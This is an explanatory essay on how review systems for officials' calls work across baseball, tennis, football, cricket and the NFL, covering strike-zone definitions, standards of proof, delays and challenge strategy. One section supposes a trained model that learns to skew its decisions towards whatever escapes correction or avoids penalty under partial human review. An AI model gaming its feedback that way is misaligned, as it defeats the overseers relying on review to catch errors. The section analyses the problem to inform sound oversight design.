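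Researchers also disagree about which edges moved. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, compared 2025 with early 2026 and estimated that, for a six-foot batter, the top of the called zone dropped about an inch and the bottom half an inch, with no meaningful change in width. Lee and colleagues found the largest shifts at the bottom and outside edges, with the bottom edge moving up. The two estimates use different baselines. In its public data, MLB also switched in 2026 from measuring pitches at the front of home plate to measuring them at its middle. Pitches fall as they cross the plate, so a comparison that did not adjust for the switch would make the whole zone seem to move down.

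Umpires kept some older habits after the change. They still called the widest zone when the count was three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when it was no balls and two strikes, much as Green and Daniels had found. But differences linked to players' reputations narrowed. Batters with several All-Star selections had generally had a smaller strike zone than other batters, and that gap was much smaller in 2026.

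### After an overturned call

Lee and colleagues also examined what umpires did after the system overturned their calls. They compared these calls with challenged calls that the system upheld, because the umpire was under review in both cases but was shown to be wrong only in the first. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, his zone appeared to shrink, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.145). He adjusted mostly at the edge where he had made the mistake, and his calls did not become consistently sharper.

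Neither adjustment was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, but the estimates are imprecise, so a small lasting effect is possible. The umpire also gets rather poor feedback, because the system rules only on pitches that players challenge. If single corrections fade this quickly, they are unlikely to explain why umpires called a different zone all season. The new definition, or the standing possibility of a challenge, is a more plausible explanation.

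### If the first decision-maker is a trained model

When developers further train a model on the results of human reviews of some of its decisions, its decisions may shift too, but the direction depends on what the developers reward, and the tennis results do not predict it. Suppose a line-calling model were penalised for each overturned call and received no other feedback. At tennis's correction rates, it would be penalised for 33.8% of its wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of its wrong "out" calls. Human officials facing the same rates leaned towards "in", but by the threshold formula, the model would score best by calling a ball out whenever it estimated the chance of "out" at above 39%.

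The developers could instead score the model on the final result after review. A mistake that reviewers always fix would then not lower the model's score, so training would not discourage it. The model would be like a judge who relies on the appeals court to correct errors. Tennis officials did not become less accurate on average, but they may have been protecting their pride or their careers, so their record is weak evidence that a model would stay accurate.

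Training a model on challenges alone creates another problem if the developers count every unchallenged decision as correct, because the model would learn to repeat the mistakes that nobody contests. In tennis, challenges left about two-thirds of wrong "in" calls and more than three-quarters of wrong "out" calls uncorrected. Developers could look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of unchallenged decisions, provided that someone can establish the right answer. This was possible in tennis because Hawk-Eye measured every ball, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back if released.

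Retraining can also have longer-lasting effects than a correction during a game. Umpires' adjustments were no longer visible by their next game, but a change to a model lasts until someone changes it again, and it affects every case the model decides in the meantime. This is useful when the reviewer is right. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best where the reviewer is highly accurate, as Hawk-Eye is. A person checking a model's decisions may be much less accurate, and a model trained on that person's rulings will learn the reviewer's mistakes along with the corrections.

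## What counts as correct, and how sure must a reviewer be?

To count errors, we need a right answer to compare the decisions with. In baseball, that answer is a rectangle that MLB spent seven years choosing, and it differs from the strike zone in the league's rulebook.

### A strike zone that nobody wanted enforced

In the rulebook, the strike zone is a solid block above home plate. It runs from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, measured as he prepares to swing. A pitch that touches any part of the block is a strike.

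MLB used a three-dimensional strike zone when it began testing automated calls in 2019. Wang and colleagues, who interviewed seven league executives, report that players found this zone uncomfortable and complained most about curveballs. A curveball drops so sharply over the plate that it can clip the zone and still look like a bad pitch. Umpires typically called these pitches balls, even if the rulebook required a strike.

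MLB changed the zone to fit the umpires' habits. An executive recalled umpires warning that "the dugouts are going to go crazy" if they called certain pitches strikes. MLB tried flat zones at different depths, and by 2023 it had settled on a vertical plane through the middle of the plate, which fewer of these curveballs cross.

The height of the zone also changed. MLB tried to follow the batter's stance, but its tracking system had no measuring point between the hip and the shoulder, so the league used standing height. It tested tops between 51% and 56% of that height and bottoms of 27% and 28%, and tracked the effect on strikeouts and walks. The league wanted batters to put more balls into play, but shrinking the zone to reduce strikeouts produced more walks. It settled on 53.5% and 27%, which slightly reduced strikeouts in testing. The choice depended on how the league wanted the game to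 be played, and the league would have had to make it even with better cameras.

Fans seemed untroubled by the difference from the rulebook. One said the system was "99% accurate", and another thought its margin of error was "very slim". They cited the ten-second animation that stadiums show after a challenge. The researchers interviewed only 11 fans, whom they found through their own social network, so these remarks are weak evidence about fans in general. But they show that someone can be confident in a measurement without asking whether it measures what the rulebook describes.

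### Does the technology become the rule?

Wang and colleagues argue that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". They compare it to the umpire in an old joke who says pitches "ain't nothin'" until he calls them.

This is nearly right for a challenged pitch. If a curveball clips the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone but misses the two-dimensional plane used in the review, it counts as a ball, even though the rulebook defines it as a strike.

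The technology is not itself the rule, because it can be wrong about where a pitch was. Suppose a loose camera shifted every reading two inches to the left for one night. The rulings would still be final, but players and the league would call them wrong, because the pitches had not been where the system put them. League officials have told the press that the median error is 0.17 inches, with 99% confidence that a reading is within 0.48 inches. Those figures make sense only if a pitch has a real position that the cameras can get wrong.

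The years of testing are also evidence against the claim. MLB abandoned the three-dimensional zone because people in the game thought it gave bad results, so they must have been judging the technology by some other standard. Teams also challenged only about 1% of pitches in the top minor league in 2024, so the working rule for the rest was still whatever the umpire called.

A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend, which is that whoever decides what a machine will measure is writing part of the rule, even if they call it engineering.

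### In by one millimetre

Measurement should be easier in tennis, where the lines are painted on the court. In the 2007 Wimbledon final against Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal challenged an "out" call on one of his shots. Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm, and Federer asked the umpire whether the machine could be turned off.

The system's average error was 3.6 mm. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), the sociologists Collins and Evans argue that its graphics hide this uncertainty. Viewers see what looks like film of the ball landing, but it is a reconstruction calculated from imperfect data. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show a margin of error or a confidence level with each ruling.

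In Collins and Evans's rough calculation, if the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 3.6 mm implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm, and one reading in 20 would be wrong by more than about 9 mm. On the same assumptions, and if the ball was equally likely to land anywhere near the line, a ball measured as 1 mm in has about a 41% chance of having been out, and a ball measured as 10 mm in has about a 1% chance. Collins and Evans did not know how the errors were really distributed, and they listed questions for the manufacturer about the missing information.

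A system could pass the International Tennis Federation's test even if it miscalled a ball within 5 mm of the line's outside edge, as long as the measured position was off by no more than 10 mm. The federation told Collins and Evans that a full test normally used 100 to 120 bounces, about a tenth of them within 5 mm of the line.

At a tournament in Dubai that year, Hawk-Eye ruled that a shot by Mikhail Youzhny had touched the line, but the ball had left a mark outside the line. According to Nadal, the umpire agreed that the ball was out. Even Youzhny thought so. The ruling stood because officials had to accept it.

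Collins wanted tennis to keep the system, which he called "a great idea and a great machine" in Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008). He and his colleagues were harsher in a later book. Cardiff University's *Bad call* (2016) summarises their view that using such systems to overrule line judges replaces one source of error with another.

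That is true, but the error rates differ. By the same rough arithmetic, Hawk-Eye would miscall about 9% of balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line. In the tennis study by Almog and colleagues, officials working without review miscalled about 25% of such balls, although that study treated Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth. The graphics hide Hawk-Eye's uncertainty, which is a good reason to change them but not to go back to relying on line judges.

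Collins and Evans also proposed that machines should reproduce people's systematic errors while reducing their random ones. A fast ball can touch the line, skid and bounce up beyond it, so that everyone watching thinks it was out. Under their principle, the machine would also call it out. MLB did something similar when it moved the strike zone to fit how umpires called curveballs.

Deciding which errors to keep is difficult. Umpires also used to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, and few people would want to program that into a machine. MLB has not adopted the suggestion about showing uncertainty either. Its animation shows how far a pitch missed the zone, without a margin of error.

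### Offside and the five-centimetre allowance

According to the BBC's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem*, the Premier League gives attackers a 5 cm allowance on offside, while every other competition judges it to the millimetre.

At Fulham, the assistant referee flagged Liverpool's Florian Wirtz offside, but VAR awarded the goal because he was within the Premier League's allowance. Planet Football pointed out that the same goal would not have counted in the Champions League. Gamereactor reported that the Premier League's incidents panel supported the decision because of the "thicker offside lines". The correct ruling on the same run would therefore depend on the competition.

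The officials also have to decide when the pass was made. According to *Why was Wirtz's goal given onside through VAR?*, league matches have no sensor in the ball, so the VAR takes the first of three video frames that shows contact. At 50 frames a second, for example, an attacker running at 8 metres a second moves 16 cm between frames, so even measuring his boot to the millimetre leaves uncertainty about where it was when the pass was made. The Premier League's *Semi-automated offside technology* claims improvements in speed and consistency for the league's tracking system, but no change in accuracy.

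An allowance can compensate for measurement error, or it can help attackers, which makes it a small change to the offside law. An allowance for measurement error should shrink as the equipment improves, and the German, Spanish and Italian leagues removed theirs when they adopted newer technology. England kept its allowance because the league felt it was more in the spirit of the game. English refereeing officials had estimated that it could add 20 goals a season.

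A margin also creates another fine line. World Soccer Talk called for one after a correct but very narrow offside decision cancelled an FA Cup goal. A margin might have saved that goal, but with a 5 cm margin, officials would eventually have to disallow a goal for being 5.1 cm offside. The former Arsenal manager Arsène Wenger proposed a bigger change, under which an attacker would be offside only if there was a clear gap between him and the defender. Officials would still have had to judge whether there was a gap. FIFA, football's world governing body, ended the experiment after trials in Canada, according to Calcio News 24's *Rivoluzione fuorigioco "alla Wenger"* (2026). Lenta.ru's *IFAB не утвердит правило офсайда Венгера* (2026) reported that IFAB would not support the change.

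Machines are also becoming part of the first decision. At the 2022 World Cup, the tracking system alerted officials when a player was more than 50 cm offside. FIFA reduced the distance to 10 cm for 2026, according to TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026). That leaves VAR with the closest cases, where the measurement is least certain.

### How sure is sure enough?

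A reviewer who is not certain still has to decide. Let p be the probability, once the reviewer has seen the evidence, that the first decision was wrong. Keeping the decision produces an average of p errors, and reversing it produces 1 − p. Suppose that every reversal, right or wrong, also has an extra cost k, counted in errors. The reviewer should reverse the decision when

1 − p + k < p

or, rearranged,

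p > (1 + k)/2

If reversals carry no extra penalty (k is 0), the bar is 50%, and the reviewer picks the more likely answer. If k is 0.6, the bar is 80%. If k is 1 or more, the reviewer should never reverse a decision, even one that is certainly wrong.

If 100 calls each have a 70% chance of being wrong, keeping them all leaves 70 errors and reversing them all leaves 30. But when k is 0.6, each reversal counts as an extra 0.6 of an error, so reversing all 100 adds 60 and brings the total to 90. The league would rather keep the calls, even though that leaves 40 more wrong decisions, which anyone watching the replays may notice.

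The extra harm from reversing a call might include damage to the referee's authority, or the trouble of restarting play from a different place. The time spent watching the replay should not count, because it is lost whatever the reviewer decides. Dorf (2015), in *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High*, adds that a high bar can make reviews longer, because officials who already think a call was wrong have to keep looking for an angle that proves it. Baseball Prospectus complained that umpires' reviews used two slow-motion looks to find the mistake and six more to check whether the rules allowed a correction.

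A league could also arrive at a high bar by treating a wrong reversal as worse than a wrong decision left alone. If a wrong reversal counts as r errors, and reversals have no other drawback, the reviewer should reverse when p exceeds r/(1 + r). An r of 4 gives the same 80% bar. An r of 10 gives 91%, and matches the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than one innocent person to suffer. In Slate, the law professor Mitchell Berman argues that this weighting makes sense for criminal convictions but seems silly for replay, which leagues introduced to reduce errors.

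Leagues state in words how sure a reviewer must be, and reviewers can interpret those words very differently. *Standards of Review in Law and Sports* (Calandrillo and Davison, 2017) describes a survey in which a judge asked his colleagues what level of certainty "beyond a reasonable doubt" required. Their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. In the replay formula, those levels correspond to extra costs of 0.52 and 0.90 for a reversal, so two reviewers could use the same phrase and disagree greatly about that cost.

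### "Clear and obvious"

VAR's test requires more than a suspicion that the referee was wrong. In 2025–26, the Premier League's panel found 29 errors that did not meet that test.

Five former players may agree on exactly where a defender's foot went and still disagree about whether the tackle was a foul. For some football decisions like this, p is closer to the share of competent referees who would have ruled the other way, because no physical fact settles the question. If seven out of ten referees would have given a penalty, the referee's decision not to give one stands under an 80% bar.

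"Obvious" can also refer to how serious the mistake was. Nearly every referee might agree that a slight push was a foul and still think it too minor for VAR. The formula covers only how sure the reviewer is, so a league that also wants to ignore minor mistakes needs a separate test for how serious a mistake is.

UEFA, which runs European football, launched a website called Clear Line in August 2026 to explain the standard, with more than 100 clips showing when VAR should intervene. From the 2026–27 season, UEFA wants VAR to concentrate on clear and serious errors, the news agency ANI reported in *UEFA's 'Clear Line' Platform Tackles VAR Confusion* (2026). The clips may help officials apply the same standard, but they do not settle whether it is set at the right level.

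### "Umpire's call"

Under cricket's "umpire's call" rule, the on-field ruling stands when the software shows the ball only clipping the stumps. This sets a high bar for reversal. *Bad call*, by Cardiff researchers, praises cricket for recognising a region of uncertainty and using technology to support umpires.

The rule probably makes decisions somewhat less accurate. If the prediction is unbiased and shows the ball clipping the stumps, a hit is more likely than a miss. A reviewer who wanted only to minimise errors would therefore give the batter out, unless the umpire had information that the software lacked. But in a 2010 paper summarised in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Collins argues that justice is not the same as accuracy and that restrained use of technology serves justice best.

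But umpire's call is unfair in its own way, since two identical balls can produce opposite results. In 2008, Collins and Evans suggested that the software could instead use a smaller virtual set of stumps, with any ball that missed them being "not out". This would always give the batter the benefit of the doubt, as cricket traditionally does. The Premier League's offside allowance works similarly, because it applies whatever the assistant referee decided. A fixed margin therefore suits a league that mainly wants to treat like cases alike. Deferring to the umpire makes more sense if the league thinks the umpire's judgement adds information, or if overruling umpires does harm in itself.

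### The pass-interference trial

In January 2019 the New Orleans Saints were close to reaching the Super Bowl, the final of America's National Football League (NFL), when a Los Angeles Rams defender hit a Saints receiver before the ball arrived. This is pass interference, but the officials did not call it, and the Saints lost. Two months later the team owners voted 31–1 to allow video review of pass interference for one season, according to *Pass interference replay not expected for 2020 season* on the league's website.

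The NFL set a high bar for reversing a pass interference ruling, requiring "clear and obvious visual evidence" that it was wrong. It also made reviews harder to start late in each half, when a replay official decides whether to stop the game. The league explained that pass interference was more subjective than other reviewable plays and that it wanted to avoid too many stoppages.

Reviewers changed 24 of 101 decisions, according to Bleacher Report. That rate does not show whether they were too strict, because nobody knows how many of the 101 were wrong. *PI review to be discussed following 2019 season*, also on the league's website, reported the more telling complaint that there seemed to be little or no standard for what counted as interference on review. Only eight of the 32 teams voted to keep the rule, and keeping it required 24. The Saints, who had pushed for the rule, were eliminated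 from the next playoffs on another disputed play, which this time officials reviewed and let stand.

In Sports Illustrated's *Why the NFL Scrapped Pass Interference Replay Review for 2020* (2020), Rich McKay, who chaired the league's rules committee, said that it had always feared putting "a totally subjective play into replay". Subjectivity cannot be the whole reason the review was scrapped, since association football has kept VAR, which reviews penalty decisions that are just as subjective. But requiring a clear and obvious mistake was a poor remedy for the NFL's problem, because officials who disagree about what interference is will also disagree about which mistakes are clear and obvious.

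### Defer to the first decision, or start again?

American appeal courts decide questions of law "de novo", giving no weight to the lower court's answer, but overturn findings of fact only if these are clearly wrong. The usual reason for deferring on facts is that the trial judge or jury saw the witnesses, while the appeal judges have only a written record. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, compares replay to a review of facts but is sympathetic to the law professor Joseph Blocher, who asked why replay officials should not decide de novo.

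Calandrillo and Davison think sports reviewers should not have to defer to the original call. Slow motion and several camera angles usually give the reviewer the better view, so the courts' main reason for deference does not apply. They accept that a high bar may discourage frivolous challenges and preserve the human element of the game, but they argue that limits on challenges can do this without protecting mistakes.

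Calandrillo and Davison's main example is from Super Bowl 50, in 2016. Officials ruled that Carolina's Jerricho Cotchery had let a pass touch the ground. Carolina challenged, and Mike Carey, a former Super Bowl referee working for the broadcaster, said he would reverse the call. The referee let it stand. Two plays later, Denver forced a fumble and scored, and went on to win. Calandrillo and Davison blame the "indisputable" standard. They may be right, but we can't tell from Carey's opinion what the referee thought, and he might have kept the call even if he had needed to be only 50% sure to reverse it.

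Dorf's example, from the 2015 college basketball final between Duke and Wisconsin, has a similar limitation. Officials could not tell who had last touched a ball that went out of play, so they left it with Duke. Television viewers saw from another angle that a Duke player had touched it. Dorf recognises that the officials needed that footage, so a lower standard of proof would not have helped them.

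Courts that review video have found that it does not always give the better view. Sabatino (2024), a New Jersey appeal judge, writes that deferring to a lower court's findings may be wrong when a recording clearly contradicts them. But footage can be incomplete, blurred or skewed, viewers can see what they expect to see, and appeal judges sometimes disagree strongly about what a recording shows. Barry (2015), in *Snap Judgment*, questions whether appeal judges should have unlimited power to reinterpret video that may be hard to understand without context. Magnuson and Thumma, in *Why Audio-Video Recordings in and of Trial Court Proceedings Should Not Change*, go further and argue that appeal judges should defer as usual even when they can watch the same video.

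Part of this disagreement disappears if the reviewer treats the first decision as evidence. Suppose officials get 90% of one type of call right, and the replay is three times as likely to look the way it does if the official was wrong as if the official was right. The odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so p is 25%, and the reviewer should keep the call even if reversing it does no harm in itself. But if players challenge only doubtful calls, and half of the challenged calls are wrong, the same replay raises p to 75%. A reviewer who ignored the first decision would treat these two cases alike, and one who always deferred to it would keep too many bad calls. How much to defer depends on how accurate the official is and how the case reached the reviewer.

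The argument about authority is harder to settle. Leagues may fear that frequent reversals will make officials look incompetent, but Berman replies that viewers can already see the mistakes at home. Suppose that each wrong call left standing after a review does extra damage v, also counted in errors. The reviewer should then reverse when

p > (1 + k)/(2 + v)

When k is 0.6 and v is zero, the bar is still 80%. If v is also 0.6, the bar falls to about 62%. A league that counts the embarrassment of reversing a call, but not that of upholding a bad one, will set its bar too high.

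Reviewers may not apply a very high standard anyway. Guggenheim, in *Blowing the Whistle on the NFL's New Instant Replay Rule*, argued that the standard the league introduced in 1999 was unclear and that referees had not applied it accurately. The New Republic's *Football, Instant Replay, and Arbitrariness* observed that referees often reversed calls on inconclusive evidence. If some crews follow the rule's wording and others follow their own judgement, teams face different standards from game to game.

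Whatever the standard of proof, reviewers can be honest about what they found. Berman notes that the NFL's manual for referees distinguished a call that the video "confirmed" from one that "stands" because the evidence was insufficient. In Super Bowl 50 the referee announced that the ruling "stands", which under that convention meant he had not confirmed that the original call was right.

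## What do delays and challenge limits do?

The time a review takes should affect whether anyone starts it, but not the verdict. To keep reviews short and infrequent, leagues limit the number of challenges and set deadlines for requesting them, but both rules leave some wrong calls uncorrected.

### How long reviews take

VAR delayed the average Premier League match by 64 seconds in 2023–24, about 1% of the 101-minute average match length. The average delay fell to 39 seconds in 2024–25, according to league data in Refsplaining's *Should we set time limits on VAR checks?* Halfway through that season, the Premier League had reported 37 seconds, down from 68 at the same stage a year earlier. Delays then grew again, to an average of 48 seconds partway through 2025–26, according to Thairath Online. It called this an improvement on 64 seconds "last season", but that figure is from 2023–24.

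Most matches have no VAR delay. If that was true in 2024–25, the matches with delays averaged more than 78 seconds each. The longest check on Planet Football's list for English football took eight minutes, in an FA Cup match between Bournemouth and Wolves in 2025. The second longest took 6 minutes and 14 seconds, at West Ham in May 2025. In both cases players had crowded around the ball, which the new offside technology handled badly. The eight-minute check took as long as the combined VAR delay in 12 average league matches. A time limit would mostly cut off hard cases like these, and the original call would then stand whether or not it was right.

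In Major League Baseball, ABS challenges added 63 seconds to the average game early in the 2026 season, according to Sports Illustrated's *MLB Games Are Taking Longer Again*. Teams were making 4.1 challenges a game, so each took about 15 seconds. theScore reported MLB's estimate as 64 seconds a game. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* said a challenge takes roughly 15 seconds at most. That figure cannot be both the average and the maximum, but every ruling is shown in the same short animation, which leaves little room for a long delay. Teams made 4.35 challenges a game over the full season, the Associated Press reported, which implies a total of about 67 seconds at the same time per challenge.

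Early-season games were six minutes longer than a year before, and reviews directly explain only about one of those minutes. Walks had also become more common, according to TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS*, probably because the new strike zone was smaller. More walks could lengthen games without adding review time.

On these figures, baseball's challenges take up more of a game than VAR does, so the total time can't explain why anyone would find VAR slow and ABS quick.

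### Waiting to celebrate

The systems differ in how many calls they leave in doubt. If nobody challenges a pitch within about two seconds, the call is final. VAR checks every goal, so supporters cannot be sure of any goal when the ball crosses the line.

Suppose that teams in a league score 1,000 goals in a season. VAR checks each one for 20 seconds while the players celebrate and walk back, and it cancels 40. If none of the checks delays the restart, the official delay is zero. Supporters still wait a total of 20,000 seconds, or more than five and a half hours, to learn whether goals count, even though 960 of them stand. Faster checks would shorten that wait, but a higher standard for intervention would not, because supporters would still have to wait for each check to finish.

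In a survey reported by Gaydio, fans complained of lost spontaneity when celebrating goals. The official delay figures do not capture that loss.

People also tolerate some interruptions far more than others. *Fans' Perceptions towards Video Assistant Referee (VAR) in the English Premier League* (Hamsund and Scelles, 2021) cites research that throw-ins, free kicks and goal kicks can take up more than 30 minutes of a match. Hardly anyone notices, because these stoppages have always been part of football. A VAR check takes much less time, but fans in the stadium often do not know what the officials are looking at. The paper also describes a study of rugby union, which has a similar video official. Fans in that study did not object to the technology but disliked how the stadium kept them informed.

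A short wait can be fun. TSN describes a surge of energy in the ballpark when a player taps his cap to ask for a review, and Defector describes tennis crowds clapping in unison as they waited for Hawk-Eye's verdict. In both sports, the crowd can see who asked for the review and what the dispute is about, and the answer appears on a screen within seconds. In football, a check begins without any request, and the stadium graphics may give only a few details.

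### The price of a correction

Dividing the total delay by the number of errors removed gives a rough estimate of the delay per error. In the worked example from the error formula, players asked for 390 reviews. If each takes 60 seconds, the reviews take 23,400 seconds and remove a net 161 errors, or about 145 seconds per error.

Nearly half of those reviews, 190, were of correct decisions. Without them, the reviewer would have spent 12,000 seconds and removed 180 errors, or 67 seconds per error. Reviewing correct decisions therefore more than doubles the time spent per error removed, partly because the extra reviews take time and partly because the reviewer wrongly reverses a few of those decisions.

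The same calculation is possible for the two leagues. The VAR row in the table combines the 48-second average with the 102 corrections and three wrong reversals across 380 matches in 2025–26. The ABS row assumes 15.4 seconds per challenge throughout the 2026 season.

| | Delay per match | Net errors removed per match | Delay per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 48 seconds | 0.26 | About 184 seconds |
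| ABS | 67 seconds | 2.3 | About 29 seconds |

A VAR correction takes about six times as long as an ABS correction, but it usually matters much more. VAR can cancel a goal or send off a player, whereas many ABS corrections change only the count of balls and strikes. The delay per changed decision is more useful for comparing versions of the same system. For VAR, it fell from about 221 seconds in 2023–24 to 137 in 2024–25, because officials changed almost the same number of decisions with much shorter delays. It rose to about 174 seconds in 2025–26, if the part-season average held until May.

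### Why queues grow so suddenly

When a review stops a match, no second dispute can arise until play restarts, so total delay grows roughly in proportion to the number of reviews. In an office that hears appeals, new cases keep arriving while the reviewer is busy, so delays can grow much faster than the workload.

Suppose that one reviewer can handle an average of 10 cases an hour and takes them in the order they arrive. Arrivals and review lengths both vary at random, as in the simplest model of a queue. If λ cases arrive in an average hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is

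1 / (10 − λ)

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of people waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

The review itself takes six minutes on average in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 an hour, the workload grows by 19% and the average time to a decision quadruples.

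This happens because cases come in bunches and some take longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save that time for a busy afternoon. If four extra cases pile up, a reviewer with 8 arrivals an hour can clear two of them per hour, so the backlog lasts about two hours. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, the reviewer can clear only half an extra case per hour, and the same backlog lasts about eight hours. More cases will probably have piled up by then. If arrivals reach 10 an hour or more, the queue never reaches a stable length.

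Near capacity, turning away a few requests therefore saves a lot of waiting. Suppose the office discourages 1.5 requests an hour, which brings arrivals down from 9.5 to 8. The number of people in the system falls from 19 to 4, which saves 15 hours of waiting in every hour of operation. If one in ten of the discouraged requests would have succeeded, the office leaves 0.15 more errors an hour uncorrected, or one for every 100 hours of waiting saved. That tradeoff may be acceptable for library fines but terrible for evictions. The office could instead hire enough support staff for the reviewer to handle 12 cases an hour. With 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average wait would then be 24 minutes, and the office would not need to turn anyone away.

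### When is a challenge worth using?

A quota discourages challenges because each failed one leaves fewer for later. Successful challenges do not count against the quota in tennis or MLB, so a player or team that was right ten times could have ten calls corrected.

Let p be the chance that a challenge succeeds, G the gain from correcting this call, and V the value of still holding the challenge for later. A challenge brings an average gain of p·G and an average loss of (1 − p)·V. It is worth making when the gain is larger, which means

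p / (1 − p) > V / G

Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* uses the same rule with V set at 0.2 runs. A player needs a confidence of at least 0.2/(0.2 + G), which is 40% when a correction is worth 0.3 runs.

Two pitches from the same turn at bat show how much G matters. With nobody on base and two batters out, correcting a call on the first pitch is worth 0.03 runs, according to FanGraphs' *An Early, Nerdy Look At The Challenge System*. V/G is about 6.7, so a player should be at least 87% sure before challenging. If the count reaches three balls and two strikes, the next call decides whether the batter walks or is out, and a correction is worth 0.23 runs. V/G falls to about 0.87, and a player needs to be only 47% sure.

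If teams lost the challenge even when they were right, each challenge would cost them V, and they should challenge only when p·G is greater than V. A player would then need to be 87% confident to challenge the full-count pitch. Challenging the first pitch would not be worthwhile even if the player were certain, because the team would give up 0.2 runs to gain 0.03. Letting teams keep the challenge when they are right therefore allows players to correct small errors that would otherwise not be worth challenging.

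V also changes during a game. letters2aj's *All The Small Things* describes a game that was about to end on a called third strike against Mike Yastrzemski. He challenged, although he must have known that the pitch was a strike. It was 3.72 inches inside the edge of the zone, and only about 1% of batters' challenges were on pitches that far inside. But an unused challenge would be worthless after the game, so V was zero and any chance of success was worth taking. Using a fixed value of 0.2 runs would lead to the wrong decision here.

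Players seem to accept longer odds when more is at stake. In Baseball Reference data up to mid-June 2026, 59% of challenges to the first pitch succeeded, compared with 38% at three balls and two strikes. The rate was 55% with nobody on base and 41% with runners on all three bases.

Even so, a 59% success rate looks low for first pitches. If V is 0.2 runs, a challenge with a 59% chance of success makes sense only if the correction is worth at least 0.14 runs. Some first pitches come with runners on base and are worth more than 0.03 runs, but they probably don't average 0.14. Either players challenge too many first pitches, or keeping a challenge is worth less than 0.2 runs.

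Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 35% of the cases in Baseball Reference's data, a team made at most one challenge in a whole game, so it must have finished with at least one unused. The Hardball Times' *When Should Managers Challenge?* made a similar point about baseball's older system, in which managers challenge other kinds of call. A manager could expect fewer than one reversible play per game, so a better opportunity would probably never come, and he should generally use his challenge at even odds, even in the first inning.

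### Did tennis players challenge well?

Economists have applied similar reasoning to tennis. In *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (2012), Ran Abramitzky and colleagues modelled a challenge as a trade-off between correcting a call now and keeping the challenge for later. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, players came close to the model's best strategy.

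A player can follow that strategy and still leave most errors unchallenged. In the tennis matches that Almog and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of wrong "in" calls near the line went uncorrected. Players use their limited challenges to try to win the match, while tournament organizers want correct calls. These aims overlap only when the player hurt by an error can see it and the error is important enough to be worth risking a challenge.

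Visibility also helps explain which calls players challenge. Lee and colleagues describe a study by George Mather that modelled how uncertain players and officials are about where a ball landed. The model explained why challenges and mistakes cluster near the lines, where everyone's eyesight is least reliable. A tennis player who challenges a correct call may therefore have made a sensible decision with poor information.

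### Wrong calls that nobody challenges

Lee and colleagues looked at 146,725 occasions in the 2026 baseball season when a player could have challenged a call. Players did so 7,381 times, or 5.03%. Umpires get most calls right, so the low rate doesn't by itself show that players were timid. But players left many clearly reversible calls unchallenged, even when the umpire had missed by one to three inches.

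To find out why, the researchers built two models to estimate a challenge's chance of success. One used the exact position of the pitch, which players do not know. The other used only information that a player could have had when deciding whether to challenge. The researchers trained both models on earlier months and tested them on the next, so that neither was fitted to the decisions it was predicting.

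The second model matched the players' behaviour much better. The share of calls that players challenged varied by only about 6 percentage points across the middle range of chances based on exact position, but by about 21 points across the corresponding range based on observable information. Players respond to the evidence they have, which often does not show them the error.

Poor information cannot fully explain why players left calls unchallenged, because they did so even when the observable evidence strongly favoured a reversal. They may have been saving their challenges. When a reversal looked likely, teams with two challenges left used them somewhat more often than teams with one, but otherwise the two groups behaved much alike.

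The fear of losing the last challenge is clearer at the end of games. In the ninth inning, teams with both challenges left won 36% of their challenges, while teams with one left won 46%, presumably because they were more careful not to waste it. The difference is less consistent earlier in the game, which may be why it is small in Lee and colleagues' results.

MLB limits the players' information as well as their challenges. Players have two seconds to challenge a call and may not ask the dugout or a teammate for help. Defector reported that during spring training the Milwaukee Brewers taped a green card to the dugout railing to tell players when the situation justified a challenge, and that the league quickly stopped this. If players could wait for a replay, they would challenge more of the wrong calls and fewer of the right ones. But every close pitch would stay in doubt for longer, even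 if nobody challenged it.

Umpires also have to enforce the two-second limit. In March, they ejected a manager after he argued that a Baltimore pitcher's successful challenge had come too late. Kansas City's manager, Matt Quatraro, told TSN that some umpiring crews insisted on an immediate tap on the top of the helmet, while others accepted a slower tap or one on the side. The cameras apply the same zone to every challenge, but whether a pitch is reviewed can depend on how strictly the umpires enforce the rules for requesting a challenge.

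Korea's league automates every call, so its teams get much more information about the machine's zone than MLB teams do. Lee and colleagues describe teams that relay pitch locations from the dugout, using hand signals or a board of nine numbered squares. MLB players see a ruling only when someone challenges a call, and the challenged pitches are an unusual selection. The researchers suggest that more feedback about earlier pitches could help players judge which calls are worth challenging.

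### Good guesses and good results

Over the full season, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers had made only 92 of the 4,452 challenges by mid-June, so most teams had evidently decided to leave challenges to the catcher when fielding.

A player with a high success rate may still be using challenges poorly. Philadelphia's catcher, J.T. Realmuto, won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75. But he challenged only 27% of the calls he could have had reversed, while his teammate Bryce Harper, as a batter, successfully challenged 66%. According to Baseball Savant, Realmuto added less value through challenges than any other catcher. Milwaukee's William Contreras won just 57%, but he made 185 challenges, more than any other catcher, and also prevented the most runs, according to Associated Press figures.

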